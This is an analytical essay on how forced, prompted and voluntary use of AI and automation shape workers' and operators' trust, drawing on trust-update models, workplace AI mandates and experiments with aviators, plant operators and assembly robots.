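The JobAssist survey is better evidence that people's use of AI can differ from their opinion of it. In the survey, 52% of workers admitted to having used AI for a task they thought they could finish faster without it, and 39% had pointed out their AI use to a manager even though they believed it had not helped. Some in both groups may have been curious or wanted practice, but the results are hard to explain if people use AI only when they expect it to do better than they would.

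The Washington Post reported in November 2026 that some workplaces require employees to use a specific number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes the article's account of research by Arvind Karunakaran, a management scholar at Stanford University, and colleagues. The researchers found that mandates may raise productivity at first, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and find ways to meet the requirement without much thought.

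Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* describes interviews with 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services firm. Those who had to use AI said their work had lost its meaning. The researchers also spent nearly two years observing two similar divisions of the law firm, which had the same AI tool for drafting contracts. One division's manager presented it as a way to work faster. The other manager asked paralegals which tasks bored them and what they would rather do, and gave them training and time to experiment. These paralegals used the tool 58% more.

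Both divisions had the same tool, so much of the difference probably comes from what the paralegals thought they would gain from it. Training may also have raised their trust, and a comparison of only two divisions cannot separate these explanations.

### What a query count measures

The clearest evidence that usage counts under a mandate measure compliance comes from a large medical-device company in China. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, analysed the text and time of every query employees sent to the company's internal AI assistant. In March 2025, when use was voluntary, only 14.8% of employees tried it. The company then required about 5,000 people to send at least 200 queries a month. It warned those who missed the target the first time and fined those who missed it repeatedly about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59% of employees had used the assistant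 at least once.

In July, headquarters lowered the target to 100 after complaints that 200 was too demanding. Nineteen branches applied the new target immediately, others did so later, and 15 kept the old one until at least December. The table compares employees' monthly records under the two targets, leaving out months in which they sent no queries.

| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
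| Sent exactly the required number | 12% | 11% |
| Exceeded the target by more than 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Repeated or off-task queries, as a share of all queries | 31% | 18% |

Employees also rushed to meet the deadline. Under the higher target, each workday in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, while each of the last few workdays accounted for 7–8%.

Gong and colleagues compared branches that had switched to the lower target with those that had not. They estimate that the switch reduced use by 29 queries per employee per month, or 30% of the average. Repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of this reduction. The assistant had not changed, so if query counts measured trust, a memo from headquarters would have reduced trust by 30%. Sales employees sold 7% more after the switch, although the sales data cover only eight branches.

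A simple model shows why these counts reveal so little. Suppose an employee would send v queries a month if free to choose, and the target is Q. If the employee meets the target but does no more than necessary to meet it, then:

recorded queries = max(v, Q)

With a target of 200 queries, an employee who would freely send 10 and one who would freely send 150 both record 200. With a target of 100, they record 100 and 150, so part of the difference between them becomes visible. This fits the increase from 5% to 25% in the share of records well above the target.

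In this model, a researcher can tell how much a person would have used the assistant voluntarily only when their count is above the target. Even then, the count depends on workload and the tool's usefulness as well as on trust. The content and timing of queries help somewhat, since an employee who asks a new work question early in the month is more likely to want an answer than one who repeats a question on the last day. But employees can ask questions without relying on the answers, so to measure reliance, a researcher would also have to know whether they acted on what the assistant said.

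### Voluntary and mandatory technology use

Information systems researchers compared voluntary and mandatory use long before generative AI. A common starting point is the technology acceptance model, which predicts people's intention to use a system from how useful and how easy to use they think it is. In *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model* (2000), Viswanath Venkatesh and Fred Davis tested an expanded version with employees at four organisations that were introducing new systems. Use was voluntary at two and mandatory at the other two.

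Employees who thought a system more useful had a stronger intention to use it, whether use was mandatory or voluntary. Venkatesh and Davis also measured "subjective norm", a person's sense that people important to them think they should use the system. It directly affected intention only where use was mandatory, and this effect weakened as employees gained experience.

Under a mandate, asking people whether they intend to use a system does not avoid the problem with counting how much they use it, because their answer partly reflects what other people expect of them. Questions about how useful the system is should be less open to this influence, but they do not measure trust either, since an employee may trust a tool to do its job correctly and have no need for it.

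When a mandate ends, use becomes informative again. An online education company in China had an algorithm that helped salespeople match prospective students with teachers for trial classes. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* reports that staff underused it when they had a choice. Researchers then made its use compulsory for a limited time to evaluate its performance fairly. CUHK Business School reports that, to the researchers' surprise, the temporary requirement led to sustained use.

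The salespeople's use of the algorithm after the requirement ended is better evidence of what they thought of it than their use while it was required. It still does not isolate trust, because they may have continued out of habit or because practice had made the tool easier to use. Asking them about trust, effort and self-confidence before the requirement began and after it ended would help distinguish these explanations.

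## How trust changes over time under voluntary and forced reliance

The salespeople who kept using the matching algorithm after their employer stopped requiring it may have learned from the period of forced use. They had seen how the algorithm's matches turned out in cases where they would otherwise have made the match themselves. A colleague who was free to avoid the algorithm would not have seen those results. Forced use hides people's trust from an observer and may also change it.

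When people can choose whether to use automation, their trust and experience affect each other. An operator who trusts a tracking aid turns it on, sees how well it tracks, and then trusts it more or less, which affects whether they turn it on next time. Some evidence suggests that trust comes first in this sequence, since people in *Adjust for Trust* switched to the AI's answer more often when they had reported higher trust beforehand.

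Under forced reliance, the operator's trust no longer determines whether the aid runs, but the aid's performance still affects trust. Operators who must use the aid therefore keep receiving evidence that might restore lost trust, while operators who are free to stop using it may receive none once they stop. Feedback about an aid's performance is called selective when users receive it only by using the aid.

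### One failure, with and without a choice

A simple rule shows what selective feedback can do:

T(next) = T + a(O − T)

Trust, T, ranges from 0 to 1. The outcome, O, is 1 if the person sees the aid succeed and 0 if they see it fail. Each outcome the person sees closes a fraction a of the gap between T and O. If they see no outcome, T stays the same. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe published models with a similar structure, including one by Jonker and Treur in which trust changes in proportion to the difference between experience and current trust.

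Suppose three operators start with T = 0.6 and a = 0.3, and the aid fails twice and then succeeds three times. One operator is free to choose and stops using the aid when T falls below 0.5. Another must use it throughout. The third is free to choose but can see on a display how the aid would have done.

| Trial | Aid | Free, sees outcomes only when using it | Forced | Free, sees all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
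| Start | | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | Fails | 0.42, stops | 0.42 | 0.42, stops |
| 2 | Fails | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 3 | Succeeds | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.51, starts again |
| 4 | Succeeds | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Succeeds | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

After five trials, the forced user trusts the aid much more than the free user who saw only one failure, although the aid behaved the same way for both. The operator with the display trusts it as much as the forced user does. In this model, the forced user therefore gains from the information, not from the use itself. People can form trust by watching. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, 24 participants rated their trust in a model after blocks in which they only observed it, and they trusted it more when it was right 90% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time.

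The outcome also depends on when the employer lifts the requirement. If that happened after the second trial, the forced user's trust would be 0.29, lower than that of the operator who had been free to choose throughout, and the forced user would stop using the aid.

Forced use doesn't always raise trust. Over many trials, a forced user's trust fluctuates around the aid's success rate, so it averages 0.8 for an aid that succeeds 80% of the time and 0.3 for one that succeeds 30% of the time. A free user without a display stops using either aid when trust is somewhere between 0.35 and 0.5, which is too low for the good aid and too high for the bad one. Free users who trust an aid too much will keep using it and discover their mistake, but those who trust it too little won't use it enough to discover theirs.

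The rule makes the decision to stop seem more final than it is. With a = 0.3, two failures in a row reduce even complete trust to 0.49 (1 × 0.7 × 0.7). An aid that succeeds 80% of the time will fail twice in a row after 30 trials on average, so every free user would eventually abandon it for good. Real people go back, as most players did in the maze when only a bonus was at stake. They may be curious, too busy to work by hand, or persuaded by a colleague.

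### Information that depends on use

Gao and Lee include selective feedback in a fuller model of reliance, which separates the operator's belief about what the aid can do from their trust in it. On each step, the belief changes in one of two ways:

if the operator can see the aid's performance: belief(next) = belief + (capability − belief) / b1

if not: belief(next) = belief + (starting belief − belief) / b0

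Trust then moves part of the way towards the belief:

T(next) = (1 − s) × T + s × belief(next) + random noise

The number b1 is 1 if the display conveys the aid's performance perfectly and larger if it conveys it poorly. Gao and Lee set it to 2 for a simulated plant with informative sounds and 10 for one with meaningless noise. They set b0 to 50, so when an operator can't see the aid, their opinion moves 2% of the way back to its starting point at each step. They set s to 0.5, so trust moves halfway to the belief at each step. Self-confidence follows the same equations, with the operator's manual skill in place of the aid's capability.

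Trust in this model has inertia, meaning it lags behind changes in the aid. The switching threshold described earlier, a gap of 0.27 between trust and self-confidence, adds to the delay.

For example, suppose trust and belief both start at 0.8, self-confidence stays at 0.6, b1 is 2 and there is no noise. A fault cuts the aid's capability to 0.2. Trust falls to 0.65, 0.50, 0.39 and 0.31 over four steps, and the operator switches to manual control only at the fourth. A technician then repairs the aid, raising its capability to 0.95. If the operator can see the aid's performance while working by hand, trust recovers enough for them to return to it on the fifth step after the repair. If they can't, their belief slowly returns towards 0.8. Even at 0.8, trust would exceed self-confidence by only 0.2, so they never go back to the aid. A forced user would see the repaired aid at work, so their trust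 would recover as fast as that of the operator who could watch it.

People can judge some kinds of automation only by using them. Gao and Lee give the example of a photocopier's automatic sorting function, which they contrast with air traffic control radar, whose performance controllers can observe even when they do not accept its information. In their simulations, operators relied equally on the two kinds of automation until a fault ended. After that, they returned more slowly to the kind they could judge only by using it.

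Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain conflicting results. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, trust did not fully recover when a pump's automation improved, while participants in some other studies resumed using automation as soon as it recovered. The explanation is plausible, but the simulation can't confirm it, because the difference between the two kinds of automation follows from the equations.

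The data that Gao and Lee fitted do not test it either. Every trial in that experiment began under automatic control, so all operators saw the automation at work before deciding whether to keep it, and Gao and Lee treated its performance as always visible. Starting every trial this way briefly forces operators to rely on the automation, which may have kept them from getting stuck in manual control.

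By contrast, people who must always use an aid learn how good it is but not how well they would do without it. In the same experiment, people could judge their own control of the plant only by taking over. If forced users keep using the aid after the requirement ends, they may do so because they trust it or because they have never had the chance to become confident in themselves.

### Selective feedback between people

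Some of the clearest evidence on selective feedback comes from research on trust between people. In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's *Why So Cynical?* (2010), participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. Jeremy Dean's *The Trust Gap* gives the figures. Each of 120 participants could keep €7.50 or hand it over, in which case it grew to €30 and the stranger decided whether to share it equally. Handing over the money paid off on average if more than half of the strangers would share. Participants estimated that 52% would, but the true figure was 80%, so handing over the money was worth an average of €12.

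*Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, describes an experiment in which participants made this decision for 56 strangers under one of three conditions. One group never learned what the strangers had decided. Another learned it only about strangers to whom they had given money, as usually happens in life. The third learned it after every decision. Only the third group noticed that their suspicion was unjustified. They raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money 70% of the time. Their bias shrank but did not disappear, since 71% is still below 80%, although Fetchenhauer and colleagues later wrote that it had vanished.

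People who received feedback only after trusting someone did no better than people who received none. This is surprising because most of the strangers they trusted must have shared the money. They may have credited this to their own skill at spotting honest faces and assumed the strangers they turned down were less trustworthy. Similarly, an operator who uses a tracking aid only for slow targets can attribute its successes to the easy conditions and keep doubting it for fast ones.

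Caution may also explain the remaining suspicion. *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, which describes a follow-up study by Fetchenhauer and colleagues, mentions the argument that people underestimate others to avoid serious mistakes. Feedback might not completely remove such a bias.

The experiment supports the idea that people benefit from seeing outcomes. It did not test whether they benefit from compulsion, because no one was forced to trust a stranger. Its participants were also too suspicious at the start, whereas people often trust automation at first, so selective feedback about automation is probably most harmful after an early failure.

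To adjust their trust, people must also be able to tell whether the automation was right. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), participants made predictions, saw an AI's predictions and could revise their own. Those who then learned the true outcome tended to follow the AI more on the next prediction, while those who did not learn it showed no such trend. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people who received the right answers adjusted their reliance on a chatbot to its accuracy within a few rounds. But it also notes that such feedback may be rare in practice, since people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, and the results of financial or dietary advice may take a long time to appear. An employee who must use a chatbot but never finds out whether its answers were right has no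 more reason to update their trust than a colleague who avoids it.

### How much one success or failure matters

The value of 0.3 for a was only an illustration. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how much trust changes after each outcome. They showed 75 people 150 pictures and tested their memory in 40 trials. In each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. They then learned whether their final choice was right and rated their trust in the aid, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

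| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice reduced trust two to four times as much as right advice raised it. Yang and colleagues conclude that failures affect trust more than successes do, as Lee and Moray found in 1992 with only two faults in 50 trials. If it takes nearly three successes to repair the effect of one failure, voluntary users who stop relying on the automation after a failure miss the successes that would have restored their trust.

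But this pattern could arise even if people are not especially sensitive to failure. After the last trial, trust averaged about 71 across the three groups. At T = 0.7, trust is 0.7 away from a failure and 0.3 away from a success, so the simple rule moves it 2.3 times as far after a failure. With a = 0.06, trust falls by 4.2 points after a failure and rises by 1.8 after a success, close to the observed figures. This explanation could be tested on people whose trust is below 50, who should gain more trust from a success than they lose from a failure.

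An a of 0.06 also makes free users more patient. An operator whose trust starts at 0.6 would need to see three failures in a row before trust fell below 0.5. That operator would still get stuck, but less often and at a higher level of trust.

The effect of a failure may also depend on when it happens. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust with two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones:

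trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. In one illustration, these amounts are 20 and 50. As the totals grow, each new outcome changes trust less. Suppose α starts at 30 and β at 20, so trust, α/(α + β), is 0.6. If the aid fails at once, trust drops to 0.30. If it first succeeds ten times, trust rises to 0.92, and a failure then lowers it only to 0.77. Voluntary users are therefore most likely to stop using the aid in the first few trials, which is when forced use does most to keep evidence about the aid coming in.

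People may also judge too early. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that participants formed judgements about a robot's reliability before they had enough evidence to be confident. An aid that works 80% of the time will fail on the first trial for about one user in five, and if those users stop using it, they will not learn that it usually works.

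Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who had supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials. Its predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found that trust developed differently in three types of people, whom they call Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes a decision tree that predicted a person's type with 70% accuracy. If disbelievers' trust stays low whatever the automation does, as the name suggests, months of compulsory use may not raise it.

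### Returning after a failure

People who stop using automation tend to be slow to return. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) summarises a 2012 experiment by Desai and colleagues in which operators could choose between a fully autonomous robot and one that only assisted their steering. When the robot's reliability improved after a drop, operators took longer to switch back to autonomy than they had taken to switch away from it.

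Selective feedback could cause this delay, since an operator who is steering may not notice that the autonomy has improved. The delay could also occur because failures affect trust more than successes do, or because operators are reluctant to switch modes. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing some operators the route that the autonomy would have taken. If those operators returned to the autonomy sooner than the others, missing information was part of the cause.

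Trust can take longer to recover than behaviour. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, participants used an AI that made errors for a phase and then worked again. Their performance with the AI and their self-reported reliance on it returned to earlier levels, but their reported trust did not. A researcher who measured only reliance would have concluded that the errors had no lasting effect.

Trust may not recover even when people see all of an aid's advice. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, asked people to identify the dominant colour in an image over 300 trials, with the help of automated recommendations. Trust started high and declined in the group whose aid fell from 100% to 50% reliability, but it also declined in the group whose aid improved from 50% to 100%. It increased only in the group whose aid improved from 70% to 100%.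 Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should not start using automation until it is reliable enough.

The simple rule can't explain this result, because it would bring trust close to 1 by the time the aid was nearly perfect. Guo and Yang's running totals explain it better, although they designed their model for automation with constant reliability. If reliability rises evenly from 50% to 100%, the user sees about 225 successes and 75 failures. With the same starting values and weights as before, trust begins at 0.60 and ends at 0.55, because the early failures still count. If reliability starts at 70% instead, the user sees about 255 successes and 45 failures, and trust ends at 0.69. The weights do not come from these participants, so this calculation shows only that a long memory for failures could produce the pattern.

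The evidence on improving automation is not consistent, however, since trust stayed flat in the similar colour task that Holland and colleagues used.

These results weaken the case for forcing people to use a system while it is new and faulty. Forced use gives them more information about the system, but most of it is unfavourable and may lower their trust long after the designers have fixed the faults.

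### When imposed use lowers trust

So far, forced and free users have differed only in what they see. But compulsion also takes away control, and people may trust a system less because they can't refuse it. One way to represent this is to subtract a fixed amount d from trust every time someone has to use the aid:

T(next) = T + a(O − T) − d

If the aid's success rate is r, a forced user's trust settles around r − d/a. With r = 0.8 and a = 0.3, a d of 0.03 lowers average trust from 0.80 to 0.70, still well above the 0.42 of the free user who quit after one failure. A d of 0.12 lowers it to 0.40. The two effects of compulsion balance when d is about 0.11.

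If free users can see how the aid performs without using it, their trust also averages 0.80. Forcing people to use it then gives them no new information and has only drawbacks. The case for requiring use is therefore strongest when a tool is reliable but people distrust it and cannot judge it without using it.

Wrong advice may also reduce trust more when the user is forced to follow it. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, people who had been right at first lost 3.7 points of trust when they rejected wrong advice and 5.0 when they followed it. Right advice raised their trust by 1.2 points. Trust in these trials would therefore hold steady if the aid was right about 76% of the time and people always rejected its errors, or about 81% of the time if they always followed them. Applying these figures to forced reliance is an extrapolation, because the people who followed wrong advice chose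 to do so. Someone with no choice might blame the aid even more.

Some people may mind losing control more than others. Chiou and colleagues asked 20 people to steer a simulated rescue robot through five runs of the same course. Ten decided alone when to switch between manual steering and autonomous navigation. Among these ten, people who felt more strongly that events in their lives depended on their own actions trusted the robot less. The correlation was −0.67, but this figure is very imprecise because the sample was so small.

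For the other ten operators, the robot could also switch modes by itself. Their trust in the robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9 on a five-point scale, a statistically significant increase. In the group that had sole control, trust rose from 4.35 to 4.55, which was not significant. The two groups' trust did not differ significantly overall, so sharing control did not visibly reduce trust. Operators could switch back at any time, though, so they were not forced to rely on the robot, and trust was already so high that it had little room to rise.

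People who resent a requirement may also resent the employer who imposed it. For example, the employees in Karunakaran's research who felt devalued by AI mandates did not necessarily think the tools worked badly. In that case, d would be close to zero for trust in the tool, even if morale suffered.

A short period of required use may be enough to correct a mistaken first impression, but long use can make people dependent. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* reports that people generally trusted accurate health information more than inaccurate information, but that this difference was smaller among people who depended more on generative AI. The more dependent people also reported more trust. The study measured dependency but did not manipulate it, so people who already trusted AI uncritically may have become dependent on it. If dependency does cause these differences,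 a long requirement could raise trust while making it a worse guide to how well the tool works.

Researchers could separate the effects of information and control by showing everyone the same information about the automation's performance and letting only some people refuse to use it. If people forced to use the automation trusted it less than those who could refuse, the difference could not come from selective feedback.

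## Experiments that compare forced, prompted and voluntary use

To find out whether compulsion changes trust, an experimenter has to vary who decides when the automation runs and keep the automation the same. Few experiments do this, and several of them measure performance or workload instead of trust. Engineers distinguish adaptive automation, which switches itself on and off, from adaptable automation, which the operator switches on and off. Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski (2025), in *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, cite a 2022 review by Gloria Calhoun in which studies of adaptive automation outnumber those of adaptable automation by ten to one, and add that experiments rarely compare the two.

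### Aviators who could or could not refuse

The most detailed comparison of trust comes from the US Army laboratory that also ran the experiment by Ranes and colleagues. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues asked 24 army aviators to manage the same four computer tasks: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a target and managing fuel.

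The software estimated each aviator's workload from the combination of tasks under way. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the software picked the task whose automation would relieve the aviator most. When it fell below a lower threshold, the software picked a task to return to the aviator. The automation's target score was 80% on three tasks and 85% on tracking, about as good as a novice or slightly better.

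In the voluntary condition, the switch for the chosen task changed colour to suggest handing the task over to the automation or taking it back, and the aviator decided. In the forced condition, the software made the change, and the aviator could not switch anything on or off. The voluntary condition is close to prompted use, since the software proposed the changes. The forced condition involved only limited forced reliance, because the software imposed help only now and then and the aviators did most of the work by hand.

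Vogl and colleagues also varied the display. In half of the blocks, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and thresholds and let the aviator adjust, to some extent, how the software made decisions. Every aviator completed all four combinations of handover and display, for ten minutes each, in a balanced order. This design removes stable differences between people from the comparisons.

Either result was plausible. Vogl and colleagues predicted more trust in the voluntary condition, because people may see an imposed handover as the machine overstepping its role. But they also describe reasons to force the handover, since every suggestion takes attention to read and answer, and an overloaded or incapacitated pilot may not answer at all.

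Vogl and colleagues measured the aviators' trust in three ways. After each block, the aviators filled in a nine-item questionnaire, which gives separate scores for how well the automation performs and how well the person understands it. The software recorded the share of time the automation was on. An eye tracker recorded the share of looking time the aviators spent on each task while it was automated, and the researchers counted less looking as more trust.

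With all the measures combined, trust differed significantly between voluntary and forced handovers (p = 0.002) but not between the two displays (p = 0.098). Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntariness "governs trust calibration" and recommend that army aircraft ask for consent by default and take over without it only in emergencies.

The separate measures support this conclusion much less strongly. The table shows averages over the two displays, with p-values that Vogl and colleagues corrected for multiple tests.

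| Measure | Voluntary | Forced | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the automation's performance (1–7) | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| Rating of own understanding of it (1–7) | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0.89 |
| Share of time the automation was on | 12% | 10% | 0.48 |
| Looking time on fuel while automated | 13% | 26% | 0.049 |
| Looking time on radio while automated | 12% | 17% | 0.10 |
| Looking time on warning lights while automated | 3% | 6% | 0.15 |
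| Looking time on tracking while automated | 10% | 12% | 0.64 |

Only gaze on the fuel task differed significantly. The aviators looked at the task about half as much when they had agreed to hand it over as when they were forced to. Most of that difference came from the blocks with the extra panel, where they spent 14% of their looking time on the task in the voluntary condition and 33% in the forced one. Without the panel, the figures were 12% and 18%.

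The strong combined result therefore reflects mainly gaze. Vogl and colleagues also looked for the mix of measures that best separated voluntary from forced blocks. Gaze on fuel, warning lights and radio had the largest weights (0.67, 0.43 and 0.39), while the questionnaire's performance score had a weight of only 0.16. The mix identified the right condition 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

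The combined test also seems to compare a single score per condition, because its degrees of freedom, which depend on how many quantities a test compares and in how many people, are 1 and 23. A test that kept seven measures separate would have 7 and 17. If the test did use a single score, the p-value of 0.002 is evidence that some blend of the measures differed, and that blend could differ a good deal without the aviators' opinion of the automation changing.

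Two of Vogl and colleagues' conclusions go beyond their data. They write that forced handovers inflated reliance, but the automation was on for slightly less time in the forced condition than in the voluntary one. They also write that voluntary handovers improved the calibration of trust, meaning how well trust matches what the automation can do. Testing that would have required varying the automation's reliability, which they kept constant.

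The questionnaire results don't rule out an effect of compulsion on trust. An experiment in which 24 people each experience both conditions has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 0.6 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller one. The observed gap in the performance rating was 0.24 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 4% of the range. If the gap is real, compulsion lowered trust slightly.

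Vogl and colleagues argue that gaze is a more sensitive measure of trust than a questionnaire, and that it revealed a loss of trust the ratings missed. This is possible, since people may say they trust a system and still keep checking it. But the argument holds only if nothing besides trust made the aviators look more in the forced condition.

### Other reasons to look at an automated task

One such reason is that the aviators had to find out whether they or the software controlled each task. The software could take a task or return it without asking, so an aviator who wasn't sure whether it was managing the fuel had good reason to check the fuel, however much they trusted the software. A separate test supports this explanation. The simulation froze from time to time, and the aviators answered questions about what was going on, including which tasks had recently been automated. Their scores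 for understanding the situation averaged 0.84 out of 1 in the voluntary condition and 0.64 in the forced one (p < 0.001).

Another reason is that the aviators chose which suggestions to accept. The gaze data from the forced condition cover every handover the software made, but those from the voluntary condition cover only the handovers the aviators agreed to. Suppose half of the suggestions come at hectic moments, when an aviator looks at the automated fuel task 10% of the time, and half at calmer moments, when the same aviator looks at it 40% of the time. In the forced condition, the average is 25%. If the aviator accepts help only at hectic moments, the average in the voluntary condition is 10%, even though the aviator's trust is the same throughout.

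These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because aviators in the experiment by Ranes and colleagues accepted prompts more often when they rated their workload as high. The experiment gives weaker support to the idea that aviators did not delegate the fuel task at all when they distrusted the automation. When free to choose, they delegated fuel management much more often than radio or warning lights. If people who distrust the automation simply kept the task, the effect on gaze should have been greatest for radio and warning lights, but only the fuel task showed a significant difference. The timing of delegation is therefore a more likely explanation than the choice of tasks. The evidence for both is indirect, because the prompts followed a drop in performance, not a workload estimate.

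The aviators' use of automation also varied much more when it was voluntary, which complicates the comparison. In the forced condition, the share of time with automation had a standard deviation of 6 or 10 percentage points, depending on the display. In the voluntary condition, it was 28 or 20 points, around averages of 15% and 9%. Such wide variation around low averages suggests that a few aviators used the automation a lot and many hardly used it. Yet each gaze test has the degrees of freedom of a complete set of 24 people, so even someone who never automated the fuel task must have had a value for looking at it while it was automated. If that value was zero, the aviators who refused the automation entirely would count as trusting it most.

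The experiment is fairly good evidence that aviators spend less time watching a task when they have agreed to hand it over, but weak evidence that they trust the automation more. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare gaze after identical handovers, for instance by giving a second group the same handovers at the same moments without letting them choose.

Who made the decision had a clearer effect on performance. On the radio task, the aviators averaged 69 out of 100 in the voluntary condition and 44 in the forced one (p < 0.001). Overall workload did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.205), although the extra panel raised it. Trust, performance and workload can thus respond differently to the same change in control. Similarly, in the experiment by Ranes and colleagues, a 10-percentage-point rise in the use of automation was associated with a task score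 about one point higher, but the aviators did not report a lower workload.

### Suggesting, prompting and ordering

*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) compared suggested with imposed automation. Forty people with no experience of the task controlled simulated air traffic while watching a gauge. Their performance on the gauge measured their workload and determined when the automation would step in. Depending on the group, the automation gathered information, analysed it, made decisions or carried out actions, and a control group had no automation. Everyone did one trial in which the computer suggested changes and one in which it ordered them.

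Clamann expected suggestions to worsen performance when the automation took over analysis or decisions, because weighing up a suggestion adds mental work to an already demanding task. Instead, people performed better during the automated periods when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had ordered it. There was no evidence that this depended on the kind of automation, but with 40 people in five groups, the experiment could have missed a difference between kinds.

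Clamann measured performance and workload, so the result is not direct evidence about trust. It also has the same weakness as the gaze data from the aviators. When the computer suggests automation, the automated periods are the ones in which people accepted the suggestion, and they may have accepted when the traffic suited the automation. Performance in those periods would then be better even if having a choice did not improve anyone's skill.

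Another experiment compared three ways of letting operators control the automation in a simulated process-control plant. After four hours of training, 60 people worked for four hours, partly in quiet and partly in noise. One group could change the level of automation freely, another received prompts, and the third had a "forced choice". That name is misleading here, because operators in the third group had to choose a level of automation but, like those in the other two, set it themselves.

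All three arrangements helped reduce the harm from noise, partly because the operators chose higher levels of automation when it was noisy. Forced choice had marginal advantages over the other two. The effect of noise is the more useful result for measuring trust. As in Patton's experiment with more ships to search, people used more automation because the work had become harder, which doesn't show that they trusted it more.

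The slight advantage of forced choice may have to do with inertia. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) pools five experiments in which 154 operators could choose between up to six levels of automation. About 95% of them used one favourite level more than half of the time. They preferred the middle levels to either end of the scale, seldom switched, and usually moved only a little when they did. Requiring operators to choose at set moments at least makes them reconsider a setting they could otherwise leave alone.

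Because of this inertia, experimenters who compare free with forced use may be comparing a level of automation that people chose once with one that someone else chose for them. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2018) raises the possibility of designers fitting the division of tasks to each person's traits, preferences and likely errors. If an operator receives the level they would have picked, any fall in trust would be due to losing the choice.

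A later experiment with a simulated plant of this kind compared operators who controlled the automation with operators whose automation changed by itself, in response to either events in the plant or the operator's own performance. The 36 participants trained for three hours and then worked for four. No arrangement produced clearly better performance, but the operators who controlled the automation managed the plant more actively and reported more self-confidence than the others. Those whose own performance triggered the changes reported the highest workload, fatigue and anxiety.

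The plant experiments by Lee and Moray suggested that people who are more confident in themselves rely on automation less. By raising self-confidence, giving people control could therefore lower their use of automation without changing their trust, and an observer might mistake the lower use for distrust.

Researchers who study control over automation often look at such feelings instead of trust. Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann (2024), for example, focus on perceived autonomy and competence, satisfaction and how operators see their own role. An experiment with a real robot shows why these can't be used as substitutes for trust.

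### A robot that changes its pace

Berretta and colleagues had 27 people assemble gearboxes with a robot arm, which held the gears, placed the parts and inserted the screws. Everyone had to work with the robot, and the groups differed in how the robot's speed was set. For one group, the speed was fixed at 65% of the maximum. For another, the robot slowed down as the person's head or hands came closer and stopped when they were 25 centimetres away. A third group could switch between three speeds with buttons.

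The participants first built one gearbox by hand and then four with the robot. They rated their trust in this particular robot before and after working with it, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Who set the speed | People | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fixed) | 10 | 3.20 | 4.42 |
| The robot | 6 | 4.43 | 4.57 |
| The participant | 11 | 3.96 | 4.35 |

Trust rose significantly over time (p = 0.004). The differences between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), as did the differences in how much they changed (p = 0.054). The groups already differed before they had received instructions on how the robot would behave, so those early differences can't be an effect of the speed control. Chance often produces such differences in groups of six to eleven people. The fixed-speed group, which had the least control, gained the most trust, but it also started lowest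 and had the most room to rise. All three groups ended close to the top of the scale, so the larger gain doesn't show that this group came to trust the robot most.

Control had clearer effects on how people experienced the work. Participants who set the speed rated their autonomy at 2.45 out of 5, compared with 1.17 in the fixed-speed group. They also found the task more demanding, though nobody found it hard. The group with the self-adjusting robot reported nearly as much autonomy (2.22) as those who set the speed. Berretta and colleagues suggest that these participants had indirect control because their movements could influence the robot. If so, formal control may matter less to people than whether the machine responds to them.

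The participants with buttons rarely used them, changing the speed about once on average. Most operators in the pooled experiments also settled on one level. Having the option to control a machine may therefore affect how people feel about their work even when they hardly use it.

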